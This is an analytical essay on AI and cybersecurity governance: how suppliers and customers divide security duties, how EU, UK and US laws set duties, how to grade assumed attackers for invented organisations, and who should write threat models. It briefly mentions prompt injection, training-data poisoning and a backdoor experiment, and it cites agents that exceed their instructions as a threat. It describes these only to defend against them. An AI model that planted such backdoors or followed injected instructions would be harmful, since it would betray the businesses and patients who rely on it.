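Large cloud companies publish how they divide security work with their customers. Amazon Web Services distinguishes security "of" the cloud, which it handles, from security "in" the cloud, which it leaves to the customer. Microsoft's version for AI has separate layers for the AI platform, the application built on it, and the way people use it. A customer that rents a finished assistant leaves most of the first two layers to Microsoft but remains responsible for its accounts, data and staff's behaviour. A customer that builds an application on a rented model takes on much more of the work.

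For C, the published division largely agrees with the table, except on tasks that need both sides. It is reasonable to say that C is responsible for access to its data if the product makes narrow access easy, but much less so if the agent requests access to the whole mailbox during setup and puts the narrower option three menus down.

These documents also assign tasks without settling who pays when a task goes badly. Business software contracts commonly limit the supplier's liability to roughly what the customer paid over a year. If C pays £100 a month for its agent, it could recover at most £1,200 of a £200,000 loss under such a limit, even if the fault were entirely in the model.

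The British code puts firmer duties on suppliers. After its consultation, DSIT turned the recommendation to give end-users accessible guidance into a requirement, and it made both developers and system operators responsible for supporting end-users after a security incident. ETSI's standard builds on the code. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract requires compliance, so C would have to ask a prospective supplier whether it complies.

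### The case for moving work to suppliers

Governments call the general policy "secure by design". DSIT describes it as making technology developers responsible for building robust security into their systems. Customers still have some tasks, but the policy stops suppliers from selling an unsafe product and leaving customers to make it safe by following a long manual.

The economic case for safer defaults is that the supplier does the work once, instead of every customer doing it separately. Organisation A, the invented frontier developer, has about 200,000 business customers. If A spent £2 million on a safer default, that would be £10 per customer. If each customer instead paid a technician £60 an hour for three hours to change the setting, together they would spend £36 million. Some customers would also get it wrong or never hear that they needed to do it.

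Suppliers also have information that their customers lack. A platform's operator can see that the same malicious text has arrived in a thousand mailboxes, even when each customer has seen only one odd email.

Suppliers left to themselves may treat security as an optional extra. The US State Department noticed the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft customers' email because it paid for a more expensive licence with detailed logs. Microsoft later gave more customers such logs at no extra charge. Herr and colleagues had already recommended in 2022 that the main technology vendors provide the most secure versions of their products at no extra cost, or cover the cost for small and medium firms.

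The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act puts part of this policy into law. Manufacturers that sell products with digital elements in the EU must deliver them with secure default settings, deal with security flaws, and supply free security updates for a support period of normally at least five years. The duty to report flaws that attackers are exploiting began in September 2026, and the main requirements apply from December 2027.

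The act fits C's agent imperfectly. It covers hardware and software products and the remote services their manufacturers build to make them work, but it leaves most stand-alone cloud services to other laws. C may therefore get less protection if it uses the agent only through a web browser than if it installs the supplier's program. The act also requires products to come without known exploitable vulnerabilities. That rule makes sense for a faulty login page, but regulators will have to decide how it applies to prompt injection, a well-known weakness that no one has fully removed.

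Britain has relied more on persuasion. Crowell & Moring's *AI and Cybersecurity Under the Spotlight* (2025) describes the voluntary Software Security Code of Practice that DSIT published in May 2025. In DSIT's later survey, 22% of businesses recognised the code when interviewers mentioned it. A voluntary code can still help small firms if large purchasers insist on it, because their demands will often improve the products that small firms also buy.

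### When one supplier serves everyone

If thousands of firms depend on one platform, a single failure can hit them all. If 10,000 firms each look after their own systems and have a 2% chance of a breach in any year, about 200 will be breached each year. If they all move to a platform with a 0.2% yearly chance of a failure that exposes every customer, the average falls to 20 breaches a year, but most years will have none and a year in which the platform fails will have 10,000 at once. Some firms would then have to wait for outside help because so many would need it in the same week.

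The theft of tokens from Drift, the sales chat assistant, was a smaller version of this problem. The danger justifies requiring strong isolation between customers and short-lived access tokens. Each customer should also keep a way of working without the platform. C, for example, could keep an offline copy of its client list and filing deadlines. Firms like C would almost certainly protect their own mail servers less well than the platform does, so the danger is a poor reason to send them back to running their own.

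### Will customers become careless?

*Are Firms and Consumers Investing Enough in Data Security?* (Romanosky, 2019) criticises the usual view that companies spend too little on security for ignoring the part consumers play. The same concern applies to a platform and its business customers. If C's supplier refunded every fraudulent payment, C's partners would have less reason to phone clients about new bank details, and the supplier would pay for the losses when they didn't call.

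The concern is sound for tasks that C controls, so permissions, accounts and payment checks should stay with C. A refund could also exclude the first £1,000 of any loss, or require that a named person approved the payment. But the concern doesn't apply to model robustness or isolation. C has never been able to inspect the inside of the model, so it can't become careless about it, and making C bear the losses from failures there would give it an incentive it can't act on.

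Suppliers would also pass on some of their costs to customers. An extra £10 per customer would hardly matter, but a small supplier has fewer customers to spread the cost across. If Organisation B had to spend an extra $300,000 on security and passed on the full cost, each of its 60 hospitals would pay $5,000 more. Some respondents to DSIT's consultation agreed with the department that regulation would particularly burden smaller companies.

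### Open-weight models without a platform

Organisation B adapted an open-weight model and runs it on rented servers. Its cloud host secures the buildings and machines and keeps B's data separate from other customers'. B alone is responsible for how the model behaves. Its two engineers must test the model, add filters, log its actions and watch for news of flaws, which is most of the work the table lists for the platform.

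The publisher of the weights could do some of this, such as testing the model before release, publishing its known weaknesses and offering corrected versions. But it can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, and it may not know who has them. DSIT accepts that some of its requirements for developers may not apply to open-source models. A publisher that earns nothing from a model might stop releasing models if it became liable for every use of them.

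It is more reasonable to place the duty on the company that turns a free model into a paid product, as the Cyber Resilience Act broadly does for open-source software. B chose the model, knows what it is for and charges the hospitals for it. But giving B the duty doesn't make it any better at the work. B could rent the same model from a company that tests and maintains it, though patient records would then pass through another supplier's systems. Or the hospitals could pay jointly for an independent test. Split among 60 hospitals, a $60,000 test would cost each of them $1,000, far less than each would pay to have the program inspected separately.

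B can also buy help, but the market is small. Perspective Economics' *Market analysis of cyber security for AI and software security* estimates that 66 firms in Britain sell security for AI systems, and only 14 of them specialise in it.

### Who gets the strongest defensive AI?

Because defenders can use the same models as attackers, developers have to decide who gets the strongest ones first. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026 and to paying ChatGPT users soon afterwards. The general version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI plans to widen access and relax its restrictions through a programme called Daybreak.

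Starting with a small group is sensible because anyone who can use such a model to search their own software for flaws can search other people's too. But it also puts organisations with good security further ahead. British officials were already warning of an AI cybersecurity divide in May 2025, according to Crowell & Moring. Levy thinks AI could narrow the gap, by giving a 200-person manufacturer round-the-clock monitoring it could never staff, or widen it if mature organisations adopt the tools faster. His company sells that monitoring, so his warning that the gap could widen is somewhat more credible because it hardly helps his sales pitch.

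C wouldn't gain much from direct access because it has no source code to examine and nobody to sort real flaws from false alarms. Small firms will mostly benefit through their suppliers, when the makers of their tax software, email service and routers find and fix flaws. They can also benefit through outside security providers, since one provider with a strong model and competent staff can look after hundreds of firms.

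Developers who want to protect small organisations should therefore give early access not only to banks and governments, but also to the companies and volunteers who maintain widely used software and to providers that serve small customers. AISI estimates that open-weight models catch up in four to seven months, so this head start is limited. If the maker of C's tax software uses a restricted model to find a serious flaw in October and releases the fix in November, C can get most of the benefit by leaving automatic updates on.

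## Should the assumed attacker depend on size, on what is held or on exposure?

Organisation A, the invented frontier developer, has to expect attackers that Organisation C, the twelve-person accountancy firm, could not stop and will rarely face. A standard meant for both therefore needs a rule for deciding which attackers each should plan for. The rule could set the same minimum for everyone, or it could be based on an organisation's size, the harm a breach would cause, or exposure, meaning how easily outsiders can reach a system and how many people depend on it.

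Each rule works badly in some cases. The most sensible combination is probably for every organisation to assume at least a low-capability attacker, and to assume stronger ones for particular assets based on their exposure and the harm a compromise would cause. Size should affect how an organisation gets its protection, but not which attackers it assumes.

### The case for each rule

A floor works well against attackers who don't choose their victims. A criminal trying a million stolen passwords doesn't pick firms by size, so all firms need roughly the same first defences. Assessors can easily check whether a firm meets the floor, and no firm can get below it by underrating its own risks. But a floor high enough to keep a foreign intelligence service out of A would bankrupt C.

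Size is the easiest of the three to measure. A regulator can read staff numbers and revenue in a company's accounts, and the company knows in advance which rules apply. Larger firms also tend to have more to steal, and a larger share of them report cyber crimes. Cost is another reason to consider size. California's legislators wanted the state's frontier AI law to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Banerjee and Aarne limit their security proposals to frontier systems for a similar reason, though their criteria are a model's capability and training budget, not the company's headcount.

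A harm rule puts protection where a breach would hurt most, and it can count harm to people outside the organisation. This suits AI because a few people can own a model that would let a thief do enormous damage. The European Commission takes this view of "systemic risks", which it describes as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others with an equivalent impact. The difficulty is that the organisation that would pay for the protection is usually the one estimating the harm.

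Exposure matters because attackers choose targets they can reach and targets that lead them to other victims. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese intelligence poisoning the training data of a popular coding agent in 2028. In their scenario, millions of engineers use the agent, and banks and government agencies spend nine months installing software with flaws the spies know how to exploit. Attacking one company lets the spies reach much of the economy, so a rule based on that company's own losses would leave out most of the effects.

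### Where the laws draw the line

The EU's AI Act uses the computing power spent on training a model as a rough sign of how dangerous it could be. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) is presumed to carry systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic calculations. Ten thousand chips that each did 10^15 calculations a second would reach that number in

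10^25 ÷ (10^4 × 10^15) = 1,000,000 seconds,

or about 12 days.

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. The act doesn't specify which attackers the provider must protect against. A provider can show compliance by following the EU's code of practice, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as voluntary but a possible guide to global norms. ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* lists some of the code's measures, such as a register of every device that stores an unreleased model's weights and regular inspections of data centres for unauthorised people or equipment.

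The EU starts with compute but can adjust the result for harm and exposure. A model above the compute threshold is presumed to pose a systemic risk, but its provider can try to show that the model's capabilities don't pose one (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Thresholds could also take account of how many users a model may affect, according to an introductory passage of the act reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu.

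Laws in three American states set duties by both training compute and company size. The earliest, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning by the developer. A company that trains one is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to publish and follow a safety framework, which must describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft or modification by insiders and outsiders.

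New York's RAISE Act, as amended by *S. 8828* (New York State Senate), has the same thresholds but requires developers to describe their practices "in detail". It exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). Illinois passed a similar law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly, SB 315). From 2028 it will also require a yearly audit by an independent firm that can read the unredacted documents.

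None of these three laws specifies how capable the insiders and outsiders it mentions might be. A developer could plan only for a bored employee and a petty criminal and still have a framework that covers both groups. The laws also don't define "unreleased". A company that sells access to a hosted model has released it in one sense, but the weights have never left the company's servers. The company could argue that it doesn't have to explain how it protects those weights, even though they may be the copies that thieves can reach most easily.

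The EU's NIS2 directive on network security generally applies to organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure that have at least 50 staff, or turnover and a balance sheet both above €10 million. It also covers some organisations of any size, including certain internet infrastructure providers and those in the listed sectors whose failure could seriously affect public health or safety. Covered organisations must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures, which have to address their suppliers' security too. To judge what is proportionate, they consider their exposure, their size, and how likely and severe an incident would be.

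Financial firms in the EU fall under a separate law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). It requires national authorities to select certain firms for threat-led penetration testing. Specialists study who might attack the firm, then imitate those attackers on its live systems. The authorities choose firms mainly by their importance to the financial system and their technology risks, so large banks and clearing houses are typical candidates. A selected firm normally has to run a test at least every three years.

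| Law | Who has the duty | Security duty | How it describes the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Not described; companies that follow the code write their own description |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue over $500 million | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | Insiders and outsiders, ungraded |
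| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same thresholds, with an exemption for academic research | The same, described in detail | Insiders and outsiders, ungraded |
| Illinois SB 315, framework from 2028 | Same thresholds | The same, with a yearly independent audit | Insiders and outsiders, ungraded |
| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors | Appropriate and proportionate measures, including for suppliers | Not described |
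| DORA, threat-led tests | Financial firms that authorities select | A realistic attack on live systems, normally at least every three years | Chosen for each firm from threat intelligence |

DORA comes closest to assigning a threat model. Authorities decide which firms are important enough to need one, and specialists then work out who would attack each firm. This takes months of skilled work per firm, which would suit A but be far too much for C.

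### A small laboratory with a dangerous model

Suppose a laboratory of 25 people trains a model to design proteins, and the model turns out to be useful for making a virus more dangerous. It has 7 billion parameters and learned from a trillion tokens of data. A common approximation puts training compute at six times the parameters multiplied by the tokens:

6 × 7 × 10^9 × 10^12 = 4.2 × 10^22 operations.

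That is about 1/240 of the EU threshold and 1/2,400 of the American one. The state laws would also exclude the laboratory because of its revenue. The Commission can designate smaller models, but that power might not apply here because it covers only general-purpose models and this one only designs proteins.

A common floor would protect the laboratory from people who try stolen passwords. An exposure rule might rate the model as low risk, because five researchers use it on a computer with no internet connection. Only the harm rule accounts for the danger, but it requires defences against a state, which 25 people can't build.

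The laboratory could keep the weights at a better protected institution, stop training before the model becomes dangerous, or delete it. Being unable to afford to protect the weights is a good reason not to hold them, but a poor one for assuming weaker thieves. California's legislators seem to have seen the problem, since they note in the law that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

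The revenue test can also miss frontier developers. A new company could raise $2 billion from investors, train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have no product to sell. It would still have to report serious incidents and, if it released the model, publish basic information. But it would have no duty to publish a framework for protecting its weights, even though they might be as dangerous as A's.

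Compute thresholds also become outdated in two ways. If better algorithms kept halving the compute needed for a given performance every eight months, as they did on average from 2012 to 2023, a capability that took 10^26 operations would take 10^25 after about 27 months. Dangerous models could then fall below the threshold. Meanwhile, developers keep spending more on training, so more ordinary models exceed it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that the number of models over 10^26 operations will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

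### A large retailer with a simple chatbot

A clothing retailer has 30,000 staff and a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours. The chatbot reads only public pages and can't open orders or accounts. An attacker who took it over could make it insult customers, which would embarrass the company for a few days.

A strict size rule would have the retailer defend this chatbot as if it were a bank's payment system. An exposure rule that only counts users would also give a poor result, because anyone on the internet can reach the chatbot and millions of people may do so. The harm rule gives the right result, that the common floor would be enough, because it depends on how much an attacker could do or reach through the chatbot.

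The retailer should assume a much stronger attacker for its card payment system, so one grade for the whole company makes little sense. Owners of industrial plants already set separate security targets for each zone, and an AI standard could do the same for each asset. The assumed attacker would also have to change as the product changes. If the retailer let the chatbot issue refunds of up to $50 without a check, a trick that worked 10,000 times could cost it up to $500,000. The team adding the refund feature should reconsider the threat model before customers can use it.

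### A small supplier to hospitals

A company of 15 people maintains the software that 40 hospitals use to schedule operations. It holds no patient records, and losing its own files would cost it perhaps $50,000. Its engineers can log in to every hospital's scheduling server to install updates.

NIS2 would normally exclude the company because it has fewer than 50 staff, though a government could include it if it falls within a listed sector and its failure would threaten public health. The hospitals it serves would have to consider its security either way. A harm rule that counted only the supplier's own losses would also fail, because it would leave out the harm to patients. If an intruder locked all 40 servers and each hospital cancelled 30 operations a day for three days, 3,600 patients would wait longer for surgery.

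Exposure is therefore the most useful guide here, provided it includes what the supplier can reach in other organisations. It also suggests a cheaper way to reduce the danger, which is for the hospitals to open the supplier's access only during an agreed update. An intruder at the supplier would then find far fewer open connections, even if the supplier's defences hadn't improved.

### From an asset to an attacker

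"High harm" or "wide exposure" still has to be translated into a grade of attacker. For attackers who want money, or who weigh costs and benefits as a state might, one can start with the value of the attack to them. If an attack would gain them G and succeed with probability p, a rational attacker will spend at most p × G on it. That limit can be compared with the budgets in RAND's grades, which run up to $1,000 for OC1, $10,000 for OC2, $1 million for OC3 and $10 million for OC4.

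If we again assume that one attack in ten succeeds, a criminal who could extort $20,000 from C could justify spending up to $2,000, which falls within OC2. A gang that could extort $1.24 million from Organisation B and the 60 hospitals that use its letter program could justify up to $124,000, which is well into OC3. If a state valued A's unreleased model at $100 million, it could justify up to $10 million, the top of OC4.

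The inputs are invented, and a tenfold error in any of them could move an organisation up or down a grade. The method also leaves out people who attack out of spite or conviction, and AI agents that exceed their instructions. Cheap AI assistance has made an attacker's budget a weaker guide to their skill. Where a breach could kill many people, the grade should depend on that harm, even if no attacker would profit.

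The sum is most useful for seeing how design changes the attacker. If B separated its hospital credentials so that one break-in could reach only three hospitals, the gang could extort $40,000 from B and $20,000 from each of the three, a total of

$40,000 + 3 × $20,000 = $100,000,

and the attack would be worth at most $10,000. B would have moved from OC3 to the top of OC2 without hiring anyone.

### Attackers for the three organisations

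The table applies this reasoning to A, B and C as they are now. The grades are targets, and A and B would need time to reach theirs.

| Organisation and assets | Plausible attackers | Aim to stop | Only detect and recover from | Relies on others for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: weights of its unreleased model | States, criminals, rival companies, insiders | OC4, and insiders at every level | OC5 | Government intelligence and help with vetting; secure chips |
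| A: released models and their updates, used by 200,000 businesses | States and criminals who want to reach customers; people who poison training data | OC4 | OC5 | Data and software suppliers; customers who limit what the models can do |
| A: customers' prompts and files; training methods | Criminals, spies, departing staff | OC3 | OC4 and above | Outside vendors; customers who protect their accounts |
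| B: patient records, hospital credentials, the letter program and fine-tuned weights | Ransomware gangs, opportunistic criminals, insiders | OC3 | OC4 and above | Cloud host; publisher of the original model; hospitals that limit B's access; doctors who check letters |
| C: client files, payments and the mail agent | Opportunistic criminals, fraudsters, senders of hidden instructions | OC2 | OC3 and above | AI supplier; makers of its other software; technician; banks |

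Organisation A should plan for OC4 operations against its unreleased weights because several states can mount them every year and try again after failing. Gekker and colleagues argue that AI laboratories face state threats that no single company can handle, and their proposed remedies include shared classified intelligence and adapted staff vetting. Organisation A also needs separate measures against insiders, who fit awkwardly into RAND's grades.

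"Recover" means less for weights than for most assets, because nobody can make a thief return every copy. After a theft by an OC5 attacker, A could still find out what was taken, warn the government and help others prepare for the model's misuse. A reader who expects the model to help people build biological weapons could reasonably insist that A defend against OC5 now, and accept that A must delay training the model. Another reader might settle for defending against OC3 if open-weight models will match the model within months and it can do little serious harm.

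The main concern with A's released models is tampering. A state that altered one update could affect 200,000 businesses, which is why exposure raises the grade to OC4. Weak attackers matter too. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents, few enough for one person to write, could plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Tampering, unlike theft, can be partly undone by restoring an earlier version, so A should keep versions it has good reason to trust. OC3 would also be a reasonable choice for the released models, on the grounds that systems open to so many customers can't yet meet SL4.

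A's most debatable entry is OC3 as the assumed attacker for training methods and customers' files. Spies have read Microsoft customers' email, and a government department using A's service might demand protection against OC4. A could offer such customers a separate, stricter service and spare everyone else the cost. Stricter measures for training methods would slow research, though a company that believes its lead depends on a few secret techniques might accept that.

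B's two engineers will find it hard to defend against OC3, but the hospitals' combined exposure makes an attack by organised criminals plausible, and an altered dose in a letter could kill someone. The fine-tuned weights alone might need protection only against OC2, but they are graded OC3 because they may contain traces of patient notes and run on the same servers as the records. In case a state gets in through a flaw in B's cloud software, B should be able to spot unusual access, disconnect all 60 hospitals quickly and let doctors write letters by hand. If the hospitals cut B's access as described above, B could reasonably assume OC2 for outsiders and handle insiders separately. If one of the hospitals treats senior politicians, its managers might want its records kept apart and protected against OC4.

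C can't defend against OC2 attackers on $6,000 a year unless its suppliers provide much of the protection. Planning only for OC1 would be cheaper, but amateurs with AI assistance can now do some of what RAND expected from professionals. To prepare for stronger attackers, C needs offline backups, a list of clients' phone numbers and a bank it can reach quickly to stop a payment. A partner who lets the agent only draft replies, and keeps it away from payroll, could reasonably assume OC1 attackers for the agent and OC2 for the bank accounts. But if C did the books of a small defence contractor, it should ask that client who might want them, and perhaps decline to keep the files.

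## Who should set the threat model behind a shared standard, and who should keep it current?

A standard might ask Organisation A, the invented frontier developer, to plan for OC4 attackers and Organisation C, the accountancy firm, to plan for OC2. Somebody would first have to describe those attackers, and then notice when the descriptions went out of date, which can happen within months where AI is involved.

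No existing organisation looks able to do a good job of both setting the threat model and keeping it current. Intelligence agencies see the strongest attacks but keep most of the evidence secret. Large companies see many of the other attacks but stand to gain or lose money from what the standard says. Small firms have to follow the standard but rarely help to write it. It therefore makes sense to divide the work among them.

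### What the job requires

Whoever sets the threat model needs to know about real attacks, including failed ones and ones the victims never disclosed. Academic papers are a poor substitute because, as Grosse and colleagues found, researchers often assume attackers have more access than companies give outsiders.

The organisations that must comply also need representation, because they know which measures a firm of 12 people can keep up for a year. They pay for the protection, so they deserve a say in how much risk to accept, though their votes can't change what attackers are able to do.

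Whoever sets the threat model needs to be independent, because the description of the attacker affects who has to spend money on security and who earns money from it. They also need to work quickly, because the description can be wrong by the time a slow committee approves it.

Finally, the body has to be able to publish its threat model. Suppose an agency tells a committee in confidence that a foreign state has bribed engineers at three AI companies. The committee can add a rule on vetting staff, but it can't tell readers which attacker the rule is meant to stop, so they won't know when they could safely drop it.

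These requirements conflict because adding members usually slows a committee down, and the people who know most about attacks are often the least free to discuss them.

### The strengths and weaknesses of each candidate

Government agencies have the best view of strong attackers. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) collects foreign intelligence, responds to incidents and tests networks. It uses this experience to write the Essential Eight, and publishes a plain description of the attacker at each level. Britain's NCSC is part of GCHQ and has a similar view. NIST isn't an intelligence agency, but its process is unusually open. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)*, anyone can join an online group to discuss the AI overlays with the staff who write them.

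Agencies are independent of companies but not of their own governments, which carry out attacks as well as defend against them. In 2006 NIST approved a random number generator that the NSA had promoted, and researchers warned the next year that it could contain a back door. Documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had put one there, and NIST then advised people to stop using the generator. Governments can also give agencies direct orders. This year an order made NIST rename its overlays. That order changed only the wording, but a later one could tell NIST which attackers to leave out.

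Formal standards bodies can give a text legal and commercial weight. The EU presumes that a company complies with a law if it follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that a European standards body wrote at the Commission's request and the Commission accepted. Companies are free to ignore these standards, but the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* explains that this would be impractical for most firms. Standards bodies also hold public consultations and national votes, and an international standard can save a company from having to meet different rules in every country.

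However, an internationally agreed standard may not fit a regulator's purpose. The European Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, as a way to meet the AI Act's rules on quality management. It rejected the standard, partly because "risk" means different things in the two texts.

Industry groups know how frontier systems work and can act on a warning within days. The Frontier Model Forum includes several of the largest AI developers. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), which Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others launched in 2024, publishes security guidance. The SL5 Task Force has a technical group of about 100 people, including security engineers from AI laboratories, government specialists and data centre operators. Thiergart and colleagues thank the heads of security at OpenAI and at the data centre company Fluidstack, Anthropic's deputy head of security,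 and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. Few groups outside government could assemble as much expertise. But the companies in these groups would have to pay to meet any demanding standard they wrote. Gekker and colleagues also find that the Frontier Model Forum covers only some of the leading developers and lacks a structured way to share security information.

Open communities work quickly and are free to join. OWASP, a non-profit that relies on volunteers, published a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models in 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI with case studies. An engineer at Organisation B, the hospital software company, could propose an entry to either. But these communities mostly see attacks that someone chose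 to publish, and they list techniques without grading the attackers who use them.

A research institute can interview officials and companies in confidence and publish a combined judgement. RAND did this in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the SL5 Task Force have since used its security levels. But an institute can't force anyone to give it evidence, and it depends on its funders.

| Candidate | View of real attacks | Voice for those who comply | Independence | Usual speed | Ability to publish |
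|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASD and the NCSC | Best for attacks by states | Consultation | Independent of companies, but part of government | Days for a warning, longer for a standard | Good for descriptions, poor for evidence |
| NIST | Mostly through others | Open to anyone who has time | Same as ASD and the NCSC | Months to years | Good |
| ETSI, CEN-CENELEC and ISO/IEC | Depends on who attends | Formal, but expensive to use | Mixed, since companies supply many experts | Often years | Good for the final text, poor for the discussion |
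| Frontier Model Forum, CoSAI and the SL5 Task Force | Good for attacks on members | Mostly large developers and suppliers | Weak | Weeks to months | Up to the members |
| OWASP and MITRE ATLAS | Mostly public attacks | Open but unpaid | Fairly good, though some volunteers' employers sell security | Weeks to months | Good |
| Research institutes | Second-hand | Through interviews | Fairly good, depending on funders | Months to years | Good, apart from confidential details |

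### Who sits on AI standards committees?

The clearest evidence concerns JTC 21, the committee that writes the harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act, including those on cybersecurity. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set it up in 2021. ETSI's EN 304 223 came from a different committee, but both committees depend on experts who can spare weeks of their time.

*Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found 143 people who said online that they took part in JTC 21. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society.

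The European Commission described the committee's membership differently in February 2026, when it replied to an inquiry by the EU's ombudsman. It has no official figures, but cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee.

Neither count is reliable. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the committee at more than 300 experts, so the campaigners found fewer than half of them. If there were exactly 300, the share from companies and consultancies could be as low as

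78 ÷ 300 = 26%

or, if all the missing members also worked for companies or consultancies, as high as

(78 + 157) ÷ 300 ≈ 78%.

People who advertise their committee work online may be more commercial than those who don't. But the questionnaire came from the committee's inclusiveness group, so the people who answered it may mostly have been those who care about inclusiveness.

These shares also don't measure influence. A multinational can join the national delegation of each country where it has an office. An anonymous expert told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to "have the same line manager". A former representative of European consumers described similar cases. The group found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, but only one from most European companies. Consultants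 don't have to disclose who pays them.

A small firm can rarely send anyone to a standards committee. If C's technician spent ten eight-hour days a year on one at £60 an hour, it would cost £4,800, more than C's whole security budget of £4,500. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) has the same difficulty. In its January slides, ETUC (2026) calls the system "pay to play", because companies can earn back the cost of taking part by selling products that meet the standard. Before joining a committee, the confederation considers whether it can afford to stay for several years.

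Small firms have an advocate in Small Business Standards, which receives about €1.65 million a year from the EU for its work on all kinds of standards. It leads the JTC 21 working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. In 2024 it gained the right to give a formal opinion on draft and final standards, according to its *SBS Experts Report 2024* (2025). It also has a representative on ETSI's board and observes the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, according to its *Standardisation policy*.

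This is better representation than you would expect from the membership figures. But an advocate in Brussels can only give an opinion, not vote, and may not know what criminals tried on a particular accountancy firm last week. National standards organisations hold the votes and form their positions in committees at home, so a small firm's chances of being heard depend partly on its country. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that weaker European groups will have even less influence in ISO and IEC, where members come from all over the world. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) recommends funding and liaison roles for small firms and other underrepresented groups.

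Outsiders can't easily check who argued for what. The committee's code of conduct forbids members from revealing who else took part or whom they work for, and its online platform lists only the national organisation that appointed each expert. If a committee decided to leave out attacks by states, readers couldn't find out whether a company that would have had to defend against such attacks had proposed it. The inquiry was still open on 13 May, according to a letter of that date from the European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026).

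Attempts to speed up standards work can make representation worse. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that AI standards could skip the final formal vote if the earlier public consultation went well. They also asked for small groups of "already active experts" to finish the drafts, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports. The decision is understandable because the standards were badly late, but it gives small firms one less chance to object and leaves the final drafting to people who could already afford to attend.

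There is less information about who shaped EN 304 223. In *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, Hall, who works for DSIT, describes how the department wrote the British code behind the standard with advice from the NCSC, and how national organisations later consulted their members and voted on the European version. Hall mentions an online consultation that "a range of industry participants" attended, but not how many came from small firms. The NCSC's involvement gave ETSI indirect access to very good intelligence on attackers, yet the standard doesn't grade them. Even a body with good intelligence therefore needs a clear instruction to describe the attacker.

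### The July 2026 agenda

Gekker and colleagues tried to work out which projects would do the most for AI security, and standards were one of the candidates. Staff from RAND and Irregular, a company that assesses AI security, invited 30 people to initial interviews and spoke to five. At a workshop, 14 experts then rated the importance of each project. Seven came from industry, four from government and three from civil society. Seven other experts estimated the effort required, and researchers counted the existing efforts on each project. The team calculated

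cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

Standards ranked seventh for cost-effectiveness in the published table but eighth by raw score, because the table leaves out a project that also appears in the importance ranking. They scored 32.5 for importance alone, which was outside the top ten.

This is weak evidence that standards matter less than the projects ranked above them, because the scores depend heavily on how many experts gave the top mark. The experts gave marks from 1 to 5, which the team converted to –10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to reflect the wording of its scoring guide. If all 14 experts gave a project a 4, it would score 10. If four gave it a 5 and the other ten gave it a 2, it would score about 29, despite a lower average mark of 2.9. If all 14 experts had rated standards and one had raised a 4 to a 5, the score would have gone up by 90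 ÷ 14 ≈ 6.4, enough to put standards sixth.

The agenda's advice on how to write standards is more useful here than its ranking. Gekker and colleagues argue that public reports cover only a fraction of real attacks, especially those on frontier AI. They want standards writers to use threat intelligence from government agencies and large enterprises, which see attacks that most researchers never hear about. They also want regular reviews, and early advice from the organisations that must implement the standards.

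Three of the twelve authors work for Irregular, and two of those own part of it. They disclose that several of the recommendations, including more security standards, could expand the market for the company's services. Irregular's staff also helped to design the interviews and the workshop. RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to look for bias in the method, which was good practice but can't remove the conflict. The call for government intelligence is probably less affected, since it is less likely to bring Irregular business than a requirement for audits.

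Thiergart and colleagues thank three of these authors for their help with the SL5 draft. This is unsurprising in a small field, but it makes agreement between the two documents weaker evidence than if separate groups had written them.

### When the best-informed have something to gain

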